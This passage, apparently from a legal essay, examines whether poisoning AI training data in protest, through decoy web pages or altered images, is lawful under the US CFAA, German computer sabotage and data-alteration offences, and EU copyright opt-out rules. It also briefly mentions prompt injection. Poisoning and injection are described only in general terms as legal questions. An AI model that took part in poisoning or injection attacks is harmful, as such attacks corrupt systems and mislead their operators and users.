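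In *Adversarial Machine Learning and the CFAA*, Schneier (2020) posted the abstract of a paper that lists poisoning among the attacks whose legality depends on how courts interpret the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The paper predicted that the Supreme Court would read the Act narrowly, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and the Court did so in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). That ruling concerned people who exceed their authorised access, so it doesn't settle when a transmission causes unauthorised damage. A contributor to Lawfare argues that manipulating an AI system can be a cyber crime, but he focuses on prompt injection, which gives a running system malicious instructions. He accepts that some manipulation may be protected speech or security research.

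AI companies might also sue. The Monash academics think interfering with a model would probably breach a company's terms of service. This could matter for a protester with a ChatGPT account, but someone who never agreed to the terms can hardly breach them by publishing a web page.

Germany's law on computer sabotage fits deliberate poisoning more closely. An English translation in UNODC's *Base de Datos de Legislación* (2019) covers "entering or transmitting data" with the intention of causing damage to another, and the maximum sentence is five years if the data processing is of substantial importance to a business. The translation omits a requirement in the German wording, which appears in a bill published by the Bundestag, that the disruption be *erheblich*, or significant. A few poisoned pages among billions would hardly disrupt a company's training that much. But attempts are also punishable,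 so failure might not protect a protester who hoped to cause serious disruption.

A related offence punishes people who unlawfully delete or alter data. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied it in BGH (2021) to ransomware that added entries to a victim's Windows registry. A decoy page changes the crawler operator's machines only by adding a file that the operator chose to save. An illustrator who alters her own picture before posting it is even further from that case.

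### The EU's opt-out from text and data mining

EU copyright law gives site owners a legally effective way to refuse AI training. University of Passau's *Wie verhindere ich, dass meine Internetseiten zum KI-Training genutzt werden (dürfen)* explains that developers may in principle train on publicly accessible pages unless the owner reserves the right. A reservation has no effect on material already released under an open licence such as Creative Commons. Knecht (2026) writes in *Verhältnis von Data Crawling und Urheberrecht im Hochschulkontext* that crawling counts as copying, so a company that crawls despite a valid reservation may be infringing copyright. How far the law permits training itself remains disputed, and DFN's *Infobrief Recht 5 / 2026* (2026) reports that new rulings have made this less clear.

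The opt-out strengthens the moral case against a company that ignores it, but it also weakens the claim that poisoning is a last resort, because the owner can go to court. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that American site owners may also have claims, including copyright infringement and breach of contract. A newspaper can afford to bring them, but a freelance illustrator usually can't, and she may never find out which company took her pictures. Even if the infringement were clear, she would be entitled only to remedies such as damages or an injunction, and copyright law gives her no right to sabotage the infringer's model.
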